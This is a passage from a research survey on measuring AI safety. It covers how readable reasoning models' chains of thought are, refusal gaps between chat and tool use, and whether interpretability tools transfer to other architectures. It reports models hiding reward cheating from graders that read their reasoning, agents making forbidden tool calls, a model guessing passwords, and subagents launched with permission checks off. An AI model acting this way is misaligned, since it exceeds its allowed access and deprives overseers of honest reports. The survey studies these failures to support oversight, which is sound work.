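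Looping doesn't obviously explain this change. Extra passes could help a model keep track of an instruction while working on a problem, but OpenAI's November study connects control with RL and model-written data. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) also reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Researchers missed this at the time because the test didn't exist yet. Control therefore doesn't simply rise with each new generation.

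In the March study, RL on math problems cut one open model's control over its reasoning by more than a factor of ten, whereas the November study found that RL can increase it. These findings could both be true if the effect depends on what the RL rewards. Training on math alone does little to reward following instructions about style, but a broader mix of tasks might teach control that carries over to the reasoning.

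Grading the reasoning itself can do more direct damage, since the training setup alone can make the reasoning less informative. Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analyzed a small training run where the grader could see the model's thoughts. When the model cheated for reward, it failed to mention this 11.2% of the time at the start of the run and 36.4% of the time by the end. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the thoughts, this rate stayed about the same.

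Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar, and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning other training had made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose monitorability had not been reduced.

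This is encouraging, but the training changes what a model tends to write. It doesn't make writing necessary again for tasks the model can do internally, so a clean transcript would be reliable evidence only if the training also worked in cases that nobody tested.

### Architecture or general capability?

Astra was more capable and probably also looped. If its unwritten reasoning improved only because it was more capable, an ordinary transformer of the same quality would have improved just as much. If looping caused the improvement, OpenAI could have avoided it by keeping the old design.

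draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, tries to separate the two. The December post collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are reliably better at working without written reasoning. This is the effect of general capability. Architecture should then show up as a gap between what a looped model can do and what its perplexity would predict.

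To find that gap, researchers have to leave the looped model out when they fit the trend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier models' scores without written reasoning scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and that the line predicts a score of 50 for the looped model. If the looped model scores 63.2, it is 13.2 / 2 = 6.6 standard deviations above the trend. But if researchers include it when they fit the line, the line tilts towards it and the measured scatter grows, so the model may look unremarkable.

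OpenAI included Astra when it fitted the trend line, which made Astra look on trend. draganover refitted the line without it. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of draganover's post, GPT-6 Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above the earlier trend on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra is about 8 above it on another.

If those figures are right, better pretraining doesn't explain everything. Looping may explain the rest, but other changes in Astra, including its RL and training data, could also have contributed. The number of standard deviations is a poor guide to the size of the effect because it also depends on how closely a limited set of earlier models fit the line.

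The method could also understate the effect of looping. A looped model can predict text better than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, which lowers its perplexity. The refit treats that improvement as general capability, even though it came from the architecture, so the gap includes only the effect of looping beyond that improvement.

By a rough calculation, doubling a model's layers could increase its horizon without writing about sixfold. The post on Astra's architecture cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles this horizon. Twice as many layers would then give ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 doublings of the horizon. That would raise GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19 minutes, close to the central estimate for Astra.

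The match may be a coincidence. Repeated layers probably help less than new ones, the estimate of 1.3 comes from comparisons that have several confounders, and Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not GPT-5.5. But the calculation makes it hard to treat "within a factor of two" as proof that the architecture had little effect.

Redwood says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. This is compatible with Pachocki's view that monitoring would get harder anyway. The evidence so far best supports a steady loss of monitorability from better pretraining, and a further loss from some architecture changes. Control over the text seems to depend more on training.

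Researchers could separate these causes better by training a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data to the same perplexity, giving both the same later training, and comparing what they can do without written reasoning. They could also run one looped model with different numbers of passes, which changes its depth but not its weights. If its horizon rose steeply with each added pass, the extra depth would be the likely cause.

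If pretraining alone weakens the argument from necessity, a developer can't preserve it just by keeping the same architecture. A clean transcript from a better-pretrained transformer would be weaker evidence than the same transcript from its predecessor, even if both had the same number of layers. According to Barlark's summary, draganover reasons that stopping the growth of unwritten reasoning would probably require an end to improvements in perplexity, and that even that would not be enough, since changes in architecture can still increase unwritten reasoning.

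Depth has one practical advantage over monitorability and unwritten reasoning, which can be measured only once there is a model to test. Redwood notes that a developer can calculate depth from a design before training begins, and so can reject the design before spending money on it. draganover wants all frontier developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their horizons without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. Figures from several companies, including some that don't use looping, could help outsiders better estimate how much the architecture contributes.

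## Test results across new interfaces and reasoning modes

Developers often use the same model weights to answer questions in a chat window, operate a web browser, or reason at length before replying. If a model refused 95% of harmful requests in chat, its developer would want to know whether it will refuse as many when it has tools. This should be an easier case than a new architecture, because the weights haven't changed.

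### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to people in two countries. They need measurement invariance, which *Position* (2025), a paper on giving human tests to AI, defines as the requirement that test items measure the same thing in each group. In a simple model, the score on an item is

x = τ + λη + noise

where η is the person's level of the trait, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, and τ is the score of someone whose trait level is zero. Strict invariance requires τ, λ and the noise to be the same in both groups. A weaker form, metric invariance, requires only the same λ.

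For AI, the two groups can be the same model in two settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's caution η is 8 and its refusal rate is 50 + 5η in chat, or 90%, and 20 + 5η with tools, or 60%. Because the slope λ is 5 in both settings, a more cautious model refuses more in both, and the chat test ranks models correctly for tool use. But a developer who expected the 90% rate to hold with tools would overestimate the refusal rate by 30 percentage points. If λ were zero with tools, every model would refuse 20% of requests there, and the chat test could not even rank models for tool use.

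Questionnaires written for people can fail badly when given to language models. People who agree with "I am talkative" tend to disagree with "I am quiet". *GYROval* (2026) recounts a study of 56 models in which scores on such opposite items correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, compared with −0.69 to −0.82 in people. The models mostly tended to agree or disagree regardless of the item. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that 17 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behavior in realistic tasks, and sometimes contradicted it.

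Strict invariance may be too demanding a requirement, since *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of social values does not meet it across countries. A safety test that lacks strict invariance might still give correct rankings. The trait being measured must also exist, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that a benchmark can measure a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests only if the model has one.

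A gap between two settings can have three causes:

- The model's disposition differs between them. For example, it may be less willing to refuse when it has tools.
- The test has stopped measuring the disposition. A grader that looks for words of refusal will miss harm in a tool call.
- The new setting offers actions that the old one lacked. A chat model asked for a patient's records may reply that it can't access them, which a grader might count as a refusal, though the model would have fetched the records if it could.

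### From chat to browsers and tools

In an early test, a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) cite that result and report a larger study of six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools in fields such as finance and medicine, and analyzed 17,420 runs.

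Sometimes a model refused in its final message after it had already made a forbidden tool call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came after such a call, compared with 7% of Claude's. When the instructions included safety reminders instead, the share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. A grader that checked only the final message would have counted all these runs as safe, so at least part of the problem is that such a test misses forbidden tool calls.

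Tool-call safety scores are also hard to interpret because a model can avoid forbidden calls by making no calls at all. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance. However, making no call may be the right response to a harmful request, so excluding those runs may also exclude many of Claude's successes. DeepSeek's score is more clearly misleading. Encouraging it to use tools raised its rate of avoiding forbidden calls from 21% to 50%, largely because it used tools less.

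Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared settings more directly by writing matched chat and tool versions of each request. They then looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools, five open models made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of those requests. Safety reminders reduced the rate for Qwen3-14B from 63% to 39%, and for Gemma 3 27B from 25% to 3%. Some of the gap between chat and tools may be chance, because a model that refuses a request once may comply on the next run. A useful baseline would be how often a model complies when given the same chat request again.

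Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, split the move from chat to tools into steps. They tested eight open models on the same harmful requests, and refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between chat and full tool use. Four of the models show the range:

| Refusal rate | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Told to use the tools |
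|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to refusals. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though they were instructed to answer in prose. In the version shown here, this step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop.

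Rodríguez and colleagues also changed the grading method at this step. They used a judge model to read replies in the two conditions without tools, but looked for harmful tool calls in the conditions with tools. Looking only for tool calls would miss harmful help given in prose, so the measured gap is probably smaller than the real one.

They also found evidence that the models still represented the harm internally. A direction fitted to chat activations separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But models needed a stronger internal harm signal to refuse when they had tools. This favors the explanation that the disposition to refuse itself depends on the setting, though it doesn't show which stage of training produced the difference.

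Chat results may still help to rank models. After controlling for general knowledge, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between resistance to jailbreaks in chat and scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks. But the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and the two tests partly overlap. Rodríguez and colleagues found only a weak match between their models' rankings in chat and with tools.

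Developers' own results also differ by interface, in ways that an average over settings can hide. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 on harmful requests, but as a coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably and also refused more legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same low overall rate of misbehavior as its predecessor, but Anthropic saw more overly agentic behavior when the model operated a computer.

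### From direct answers to extended reasoning

Turning on extended reasoning usually gives a model no new actions, which removes one possible cause of a gap. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined whether reasoning makes models better at deciding what to refuse. They gave four open models about 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,900 harmless ones, and sampled 32 replies to each with reasoning on and 32 with it off.

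The majority response stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where it changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Reasoning tended to make Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both types, and gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both. Reasoning had mostly made gpt-oss-20b more reluctant to answer, which a developer who tested only harmful prompts would mistake for an improvement in safety.

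Ri and colleagues also looked at when the outcome was settled. They cut the reasoning off at various points, generated several final answers from each point and measured the share q that were refusals. The quantity

4q(1 − q)

is 1 if refusal is a coin flip and 0 if every answer has the same outcome. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. For comparison, a 5% or 95% chance of refusal gives 0.19. A probe could also predict the outcome fairly well from the activations at the first reasoning token, before the model had written any visible argument. This helps explain why so many results carried over between modes.

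Other studies show that the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In *SafeRBench* (2025), reasoning made the smallest and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 wrongly refused 0.13% of harmless requests without extended thinking and 0.04% with it, although the margins of error overlap. For Opus 4.5, extended thinking raised the rate of wrongful refusals, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*.

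*UtilityBench* (2026) found that reasoning consistently helped four models answer more questions correctly, but also made them attempt more questions that they should have declined. By contrast, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that reasoning made almost no difference to whether three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B marked down sources with impossible statistics. They failed to do so in both modes.

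Even these comparisons don't always isolate the effect of reasoning, because switching reasoning off can also change the template around the prompt, as *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes. Its cleaner method keeps the weights and template fixed and caps the number of reasoning tokens, so any difference comes from the length of the reasoning. Most of the evidence on refusals also comes from fairly small open models. Frontier models trained to reason about safety policies may respond differently.

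### From token-by-token generation to diffusion

Diffusion language models are a larger change because they produce text differently. The diffusion model LLaDA starts with masked text and fills it in over many rounds, using the text on both sides of each gap (*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, 2026).

*DiffuGuard* (2025) found large differences in safety among diffusion models. LLaDA, which its developers trained from scratch, was about as safe as common open models that write token by token. The safest family was Dream, which started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer. *DiffuGuard* suggests that Dream inherited some of that model's safety training. MMaDA was the least safe. It builds on LLaDA, but its developers trained it heavily for long reasoning without dedicated safety training.

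If that explanation is right, the training history mattered more than the method of generation, which fits Pope's view that a model's values come mostly from its training data. But *DiffuGuard* offers the explanation as speculation, and these model families differ in several ways. A cleaner study would test an ordinary model, convert it to diffusion with no further safety training, and test it again.

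Models with similar scores can also fail in different ways. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked LLaDA's candidate words as it filled in its answers. A refusal word was the leading candidate at some point in 98% of the unsafe answers and in all of the safe ones. The main difference was that refusal words stayed in the lead for about 21 rounds in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones. An ordinary model can't remove "I can't help" once it has written it, but in a diffusion model such as LLaDA, a refusal can be the leading candidate and then be replaced.

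Auditors of ordinary language models, which generate text token by token, often write the start of a reply and watch how the model continues. *A2D* (2025) points out that a diffusion model can fill in text in any order, so controlling only the start would leave many possible failures unexamined. The paper's safety-training method, designed for diffusion models, also made two token-by-token models harder to jailbreak in a preliminary test. A safety method may therefore work on both kinds of model even when a test designed for one misses failures in the other.

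### Conditions that single-turn tests never sample

A single-turn test starts with an empty conversation and ends after one reply. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls the relevant standard content validity, meaning that an evaluation covers everything it claims to measure, not just what is easy to measure.

Long sessions give small risks more chances to cause harm. If a model has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of at least one error in 200 steps is

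1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Real steps are not independent, because each one changes what the model sees next. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that two Qwen models became much less likely to refuse a harmful request after reading a relevant web page. A test that presents the request on its own would miss this drop in refusals.

Some situations also arise only when something goes wrong partway through a task. Anthropic reports that during internal use, an early version of Claude Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. To make its audits more realistic, Anthropic now runs them in real sandboxes with its own code and draws on records of real sessions.

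Memory makes the system in use differ from the one that was tested. By its fiftieth session, an agent that keeps notes is acting partly on text it wrote in the previous forty-nine. Two users can end up with agents that have the same weights but very different memories, and the results of a test with an empty memory may not apply to either. People can read these notes today. In a summary of UK AISI's work on oversight, Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors that people can't read, or keep updating their weights between sessions. With such updates, even the weights would differ from the ones the developer tested.

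The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents that can all message one another have 10 × 9 = 90 one-way channels, and a test of one agent working alone covers none of them. While monitoring its staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched subagents (other agents that handle part of a task) with permission checks turned off. A chat test could not have revealed this, because the model cannot launch subagents there.

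### Limiting a claim to the level of its evidence

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose limiting any claim about alignment to the level at which researchers collected the evidence. They distinguish four levels: the properties that training gives a model, its responses to fixed inputs, its behavior over an interaction, and the behavior of a whole system in use.

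They write the behavior of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (such as prompts, memory and tools) and C is the context, including the users and the oversight. In their example, two medical advice systems use the same weights. One answers a question about drug interactions immediately, while the other first has to ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies. Testing M alone gives the same result for both systems, so it can't show how their behavior differs.

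Two studies support the argument. In the first, trained coders rated 16 benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction. None measured whether a model helps users check its answers, and only one even partly covered whether users can steer how the model works. Most are general benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and Chatbot Arena, and none are automated audits such as Petri, so the result provides little evidence about tests for sabotage.

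The second study gave three models 15 prompts under each of four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Coders rated the transcripts from 0 to 2 without knowing which instructions the model had received. Instructions to state uncertainties and suggest checks raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for helping users verify its answers from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Instructions that improve one model may therefore not improve its replacement. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study a small stress test. It varied only the instructions, covered three of the eight aspects and involved no real users.

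They also claim that evidence from one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. Their own results don't fit this, since adding a scaffold raised Claude's score far above its baseline. Chat results can overestimate or underestimate how well a deployed system will perform.

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that researchers can still compare models when every deployment is different, because developers could test models in several fixed scaffolds and report which scaffold produced each result. Passing a chat test can still be evidence that a model is safe with tools, though weaker evidence than passing the same test with tools.

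### Separating the three causes

An experiment could estimate how much each cause contributes to the gap between chat and tool use. Researchers would fine-tune several versions of one model to be more or less cautious in both settings, have people check each version's behavior to confirm the differences, and then run the safety test on every version in both settings. If the test ranked the versions correctly in chat but not with tools, it would no longer be measuring caution during tool use.

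Graders would have to apply the same standards across interfaces and reasoning modes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes between an agent handling the task, following the policy and making the right decision about committing to an action. An automatic score may track one of these but not another, so researchers would need human ratings of all three.

To separate disposition from opportunity, they would also vary whether the model can carry out the harmful action. In chat, a program could perform a simulated action whenever the model asked for it in plain words. In the agent setting, researchers could remove the harmful tool and leave the others. Here is an invented set of results:

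| Refusal rate | Harmful action unavailable | Harmful action available |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95% | 65% |
| Agent with tools | 92% | 60% |

The usual comparison, between chat without the action and an agent with it, would show a drop of 35 points. In this example, about 30 of those points come from making the action available. If chat with the action had stayed at 95%, most of the drop would instead come from the agent setting. In that case, a test that still ranked the versions correctly would be evidence of a change in disposition.

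A developer can restrict the agent's permissions if the problem is the actions available to it, replace the grader if the test has failed, or train the model on tool use if its disposition has changed. The experiment is simpler for reasoning modes because the available actions stay the same. Researchers would need only the versions with known levels of caution, a fixed template and several reasoning budgets.

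## Interpretability methods on other architectures

When a redesign changes a model's activations, how much interpretability work the developer can reuse depends on whether that work is a method, a trained tool or a finding.

A method is a procedure, such as the steps for fitting an honesty probe. A trained tool is the set of weights that the procedure produced for one model. A finding is a claim about how that model works, for example that honesty is easiest to detect in the middle layers.

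A probe trained on a model whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers can't run on a successor whose activations are lists of 5,120, although the method used to train it may still work well. If the successor's activations also have 4,096 numbers, the old probe will run and return a score, but the score may be meaningless. Even if the method produces a good probe for the successor, that probe may work best near the last layer. A finding that probes work best at an earlier layer would then be wrong for the successor.

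### Recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent models, such as RWKV and the state-space model Mamba, carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on RWKV and Mamba. For two of the three, they made only light changes to existing code.

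Steering activations towards a behavior changed the probability of that behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8B and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data. It had little effect on sycophancy in either model. The researchers could also steer a recurrent model through its state, but steering the activations and the state together increased the effect only slightly.

Another method, the tuned lens, fits a small linear map at each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.

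The third experiment is the closest to lie detection. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions wrongly if the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly if it contained "Alice". They fitted probes on easy "Alice" questions, then tested whether the probes could recover the right answers to hard "Bob" questions. They also built an anomaly detector to tell hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones.

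| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe, difference in averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Truth probe, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Anomaly detector, difference in averages | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Anomaly detector, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The scores behind these averages vary widely by task. On Mamba, the first truth probe scored 0.98 on one task but about 0.5 on two arithmetic tasks, and the transformer's probe did little better on those two.

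The methods therefore transferred well. But Paulo and colleagues fitted each probe to the model they tested it on, so the experiment is no evidence that probes fitted to BTLM would work on Mamba. They also didn't test circuit-tracing methods, which depend more on the architecture. For example, a researcher can inspect a transformer's attention weights to see which earlier tokens it drew on, but Mamba has no attention weights.

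Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers can calculate an equivalent. In a simplified Mamba whose state is a single number h, each token x updates the state and the model then reads out y:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ and yₜ = cₜhₜ

If the state starts at zero, substituting the first equation into the second gives, for the third token,

y₃ = c₃b₃x₃ + c₃a₃b₂x₂ + c₃a₃a₂b₁x₁

The factor in front of each x determines how much that token contributes to the output, so it acts as an attention weight. Researchers still had to adapt their attention tools before they could use these hidden weights.

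In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) tested whether findings transfer as well. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size, training sparse autoencoders on every layer of both and running the models on 1 million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

The best match between Pythia and Mamba had an average correlation of 0.74. Matching Pythia to a second Pythia trained from a different random seed gave 0.76, and matching two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia gave 0.81. The change of architecture therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.02 beyond the ordinary variation between training runs. Individual neurons hardly matched at all between Pythia and Mamba.

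The best matches were mostly simple features, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex themes often had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythias, so architecture isn't the only reason for their weaker matches.

Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba, like transformers, has induction circuits, which continue repeated patterns. For example, a model that has read "Harry Potter" can predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. Mamba's circuit has a similar structure to the transformer's, but it often writes information about a token into the state one position later. A researcher who knew only the transformer circuit would recognize the mechanism but might intervene at the wrong position.

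The two models share training text and a tokenizer, which makes this a favorable test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats it as an open question how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes through their updates.

The survey describes a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each activation to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Researchers often change an activation to see its effect. In these models, the change may also alter which experts later layers use, so it is hard to tell whether the effect came from the activation itself or from the switch of experts.

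### Diffusion language models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the diffusion models Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B in *DLM-Scope*. They call the transfer of this method "not plug-and-play" because diffusion models work on partly masked text. They had to choose between training the autoencoders on masked or visible positions, and tried both. To steer a model, they had to add a direction to its activations in every round of filling in text.

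With those choices made, the method worked. In some early layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced the model's prediction error, although this replacement usually increases the error in ordinary language models. Steering in deep layers was also more effective in Dream than in Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer. At the last layer tested, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.02 on a measure that combines the strength of the intended concept with fluency. Some of Dream's advantage may come from adding the steering direction in each of 30 rounds.

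Diffusion also affects when activations need to be read. In an ordinary autoregressive transformer, the activations at earlier positions do not change as the model generates more text. In the diffusion model Dream, deep-layer features at a position kept changing after the model had chosen a word there, particularly when it filled in its most confident words first. A probe that reads each position only when its word is chosen could miss these later changes.

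In the same study, the researchers took autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream and inserted them into the instruction-tuned version. At five of the six layers they tested, the old autoencoders did almost as well as new ones. At the deepest layer, they disrupted the model much more. The two versions have the same architecture, so even ordinary fine-tuning can break part of an interpretability tool.

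Because Dream started from Qwen's weights, researchers could run a stronger test by inserting autoencoders trained on Qwen into Dream, layer by layer, and measuring how well they still work after the conversion to diffusion.

### Looped and latent-reasoning models

The logit lens applies a model's final output step to an intermediate state and lists the words that score highest. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it on Huginn-3.5B, a looped model with two opening blocks, four repeated blocks and two closing blocks. The paper compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which passes the state through the closing blocks before applying the output step.

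On arithmetic problems, the logit lens produced digits after the first repeated block and words such as "friendships" and "impulse" after the fourth. Applied to the same states, the coda lens produced general words such as "clarification" after the first block and digits after the fourth. A researcher using only one lens could have concluded that half of the loop had nothing to do with arithmetic.

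Lu and colleagues also looked for hidden step-by-step reasoning. If Huginn solves 2 × 3 + 1 in steps, 6 should become prominent before 7 does. In 67 problems that the model got right, the intermediate result and the final answer both became prominent early, and the final answer was usually more prominent. They took this as little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out.

Huginn may have had little hidden reasoning to find. It solved only 19% of the simple arithmetic problems. On school math problems, raising the number of loops from 4 to 32 improved its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%. When it could write out its reasoning, its accuracy was at least 24.9%. The experiment therefore provides little information about much more capable looped models, which include GPT-6 Astra if Raschka is right about its design.

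Results were more encouraging for models that learned latent reasoning from written solutions. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two training methods, Coconut and CODI, on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B. These models produce six latent tokens before answering. Each is an internal state that the model feeds back to itself without turning it into a word.

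On logic puzzles, removing the latent tokens almost never changed the answer, so decoding them would not have explained the model's success. The tokens did affect the answers to arithmetic word problems. For a problem asking how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, they decoded to 30, 40 and 70, the steps a person would write.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found a complete correct solution in the latent tokens for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. They found unrelated solutions only 2% to 8% of the time. Their search could take the inputs to each step from the question as well as from the latent tokens. When limited to the latent tokens, it succeeded on only 8% to 17% of correct answers in three of the four models, which mostly stored the results of steps and not their inputs.

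A second technique, which did not require the correct solution in advance, involved guessing a step, changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded result changed as predicted. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a solution behind 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and 67% when each step had to pass all three. On Llama, the rate was up to 49 percentage points lower.

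Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the models may be readable because they learned to use latent tokens in place of written steps. A model that developed latent reasoning during pretraining might organize it differently. The reasoning was also hardest to read when the model was wrong, which is a drawback for safety.

### Do different networks converge?

Findings would transfer more reliably if different networks tended to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks grow, their representations become more alike across architectures, and even between image and text models, because they all capture the same reality. The hypothesis is empirical and is related to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis.

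One way to compare the representations of two networks is to give both the same n items and list each item's k nearest neighbors in each network. The score is the share of neighbors the two lists have in common. Unrelated networks would score k / (n − 1) on average, or 1% for 10 neighbors among 1,001 items. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

The strongest criticism concerns those global measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that the measures give larger models higher similarity scores even when the models have nothing in common. For a fixed number of inputs, the score that unrelated networks get by chance rises with the length of their activation vectors.

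Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of a high score by luck, the chance of at least one high score would be 13% for the 12-layer models and 90% for the 48-layer models. Layers in a real network are correlated, so the actual difference is smaller.

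Gröger and colleagues corrected for both biases by shuffling which items belonged together and repeating the comparison, including the search for the best layers. When they counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced, most of the global convergence disappeared. The networks' representations still matched in which items were neighbors, but not in how far apart those neighbors were.

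*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that this comparison changed both the scale and the property being measured, since the local measure depended on which items are related, while the global ones also depended on exact distances. When the paper separates scale from property, it finds that agreement about which items are related extends to the global structure, but agreement about distances is weak at both scales.

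Both sides therefore accept that networks are more similar in which things they represent as related than in their exact geometry. A probe depends on that geometry, because it scores activations along one direction and applies a cutoff. So convergence gives more reason to expect a probe to work on a new network if it is refitted than if it is reused unchanged.

### Translating between models

Researchers could also keep an old interpretability tool and translate the new model's activations into a form it can process. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that some translation is possible without matched examples. They worked with text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a passage. Their system, vec2vec, learned from 1 million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by another.

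The method trains a translator to produce embeddings that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Translating an embedding and then translating it back must return roughly the original, and passages with similar embeddings before translation must still have similar ones afterward. On new passages like those in training, the translated embedding was closest to the correct one of 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time.

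Translators learned with Jha and colleagues' method did much worse on unfamiliar text. On medical records, the success rate for one pair of models fell to 1%. Translation between two other models, GTE and Stella, stayed at 100%, but their embeddings had already matched perfectly on ordinary text without translation. A translator learned from everyday text might fail in the same way on the rare situations where a model has a reason to deceive. Every model in the study was also some kind of transformer.

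A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models from their activations on the same text. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied one to a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in their activations, but the paper left it to later work to check whether the features were meaningful.

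In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and combined those features' directions in Qwen. The resulting direction made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. They needed 100 million pairs of activations to train the crosscoder, but no examples of sycophancy from Qwen. Both models are transformers, though from different families, and the experiment tested steering, not detection.

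### From "cat" to intent to deceive

Most evidence for convergence is about things that appear in the input, such as cats, digits or the topic of a question. Any network trained on human text processes many examples of these. It also processes many examples of deception as a subject, since following a story often requires tracking which character is lying, so different networks may well converge on the concept of deception.

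An auditor needs to know whether the model itself intends to deceive. A model can represent a lying character while telling the truth. Its own intentions depend on how it uses the concept of deception, which probably depends more on later training than on earlier training, and later training differs between developers.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's other results partly support this worry. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in gpt-oss-20b for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Neither had a linear counterpart in the model they compared it with. Llama, the model compared with Qwen, can presumably describe the party's positions. They stress that the representation, not the concept, is exclusive to Qwen.

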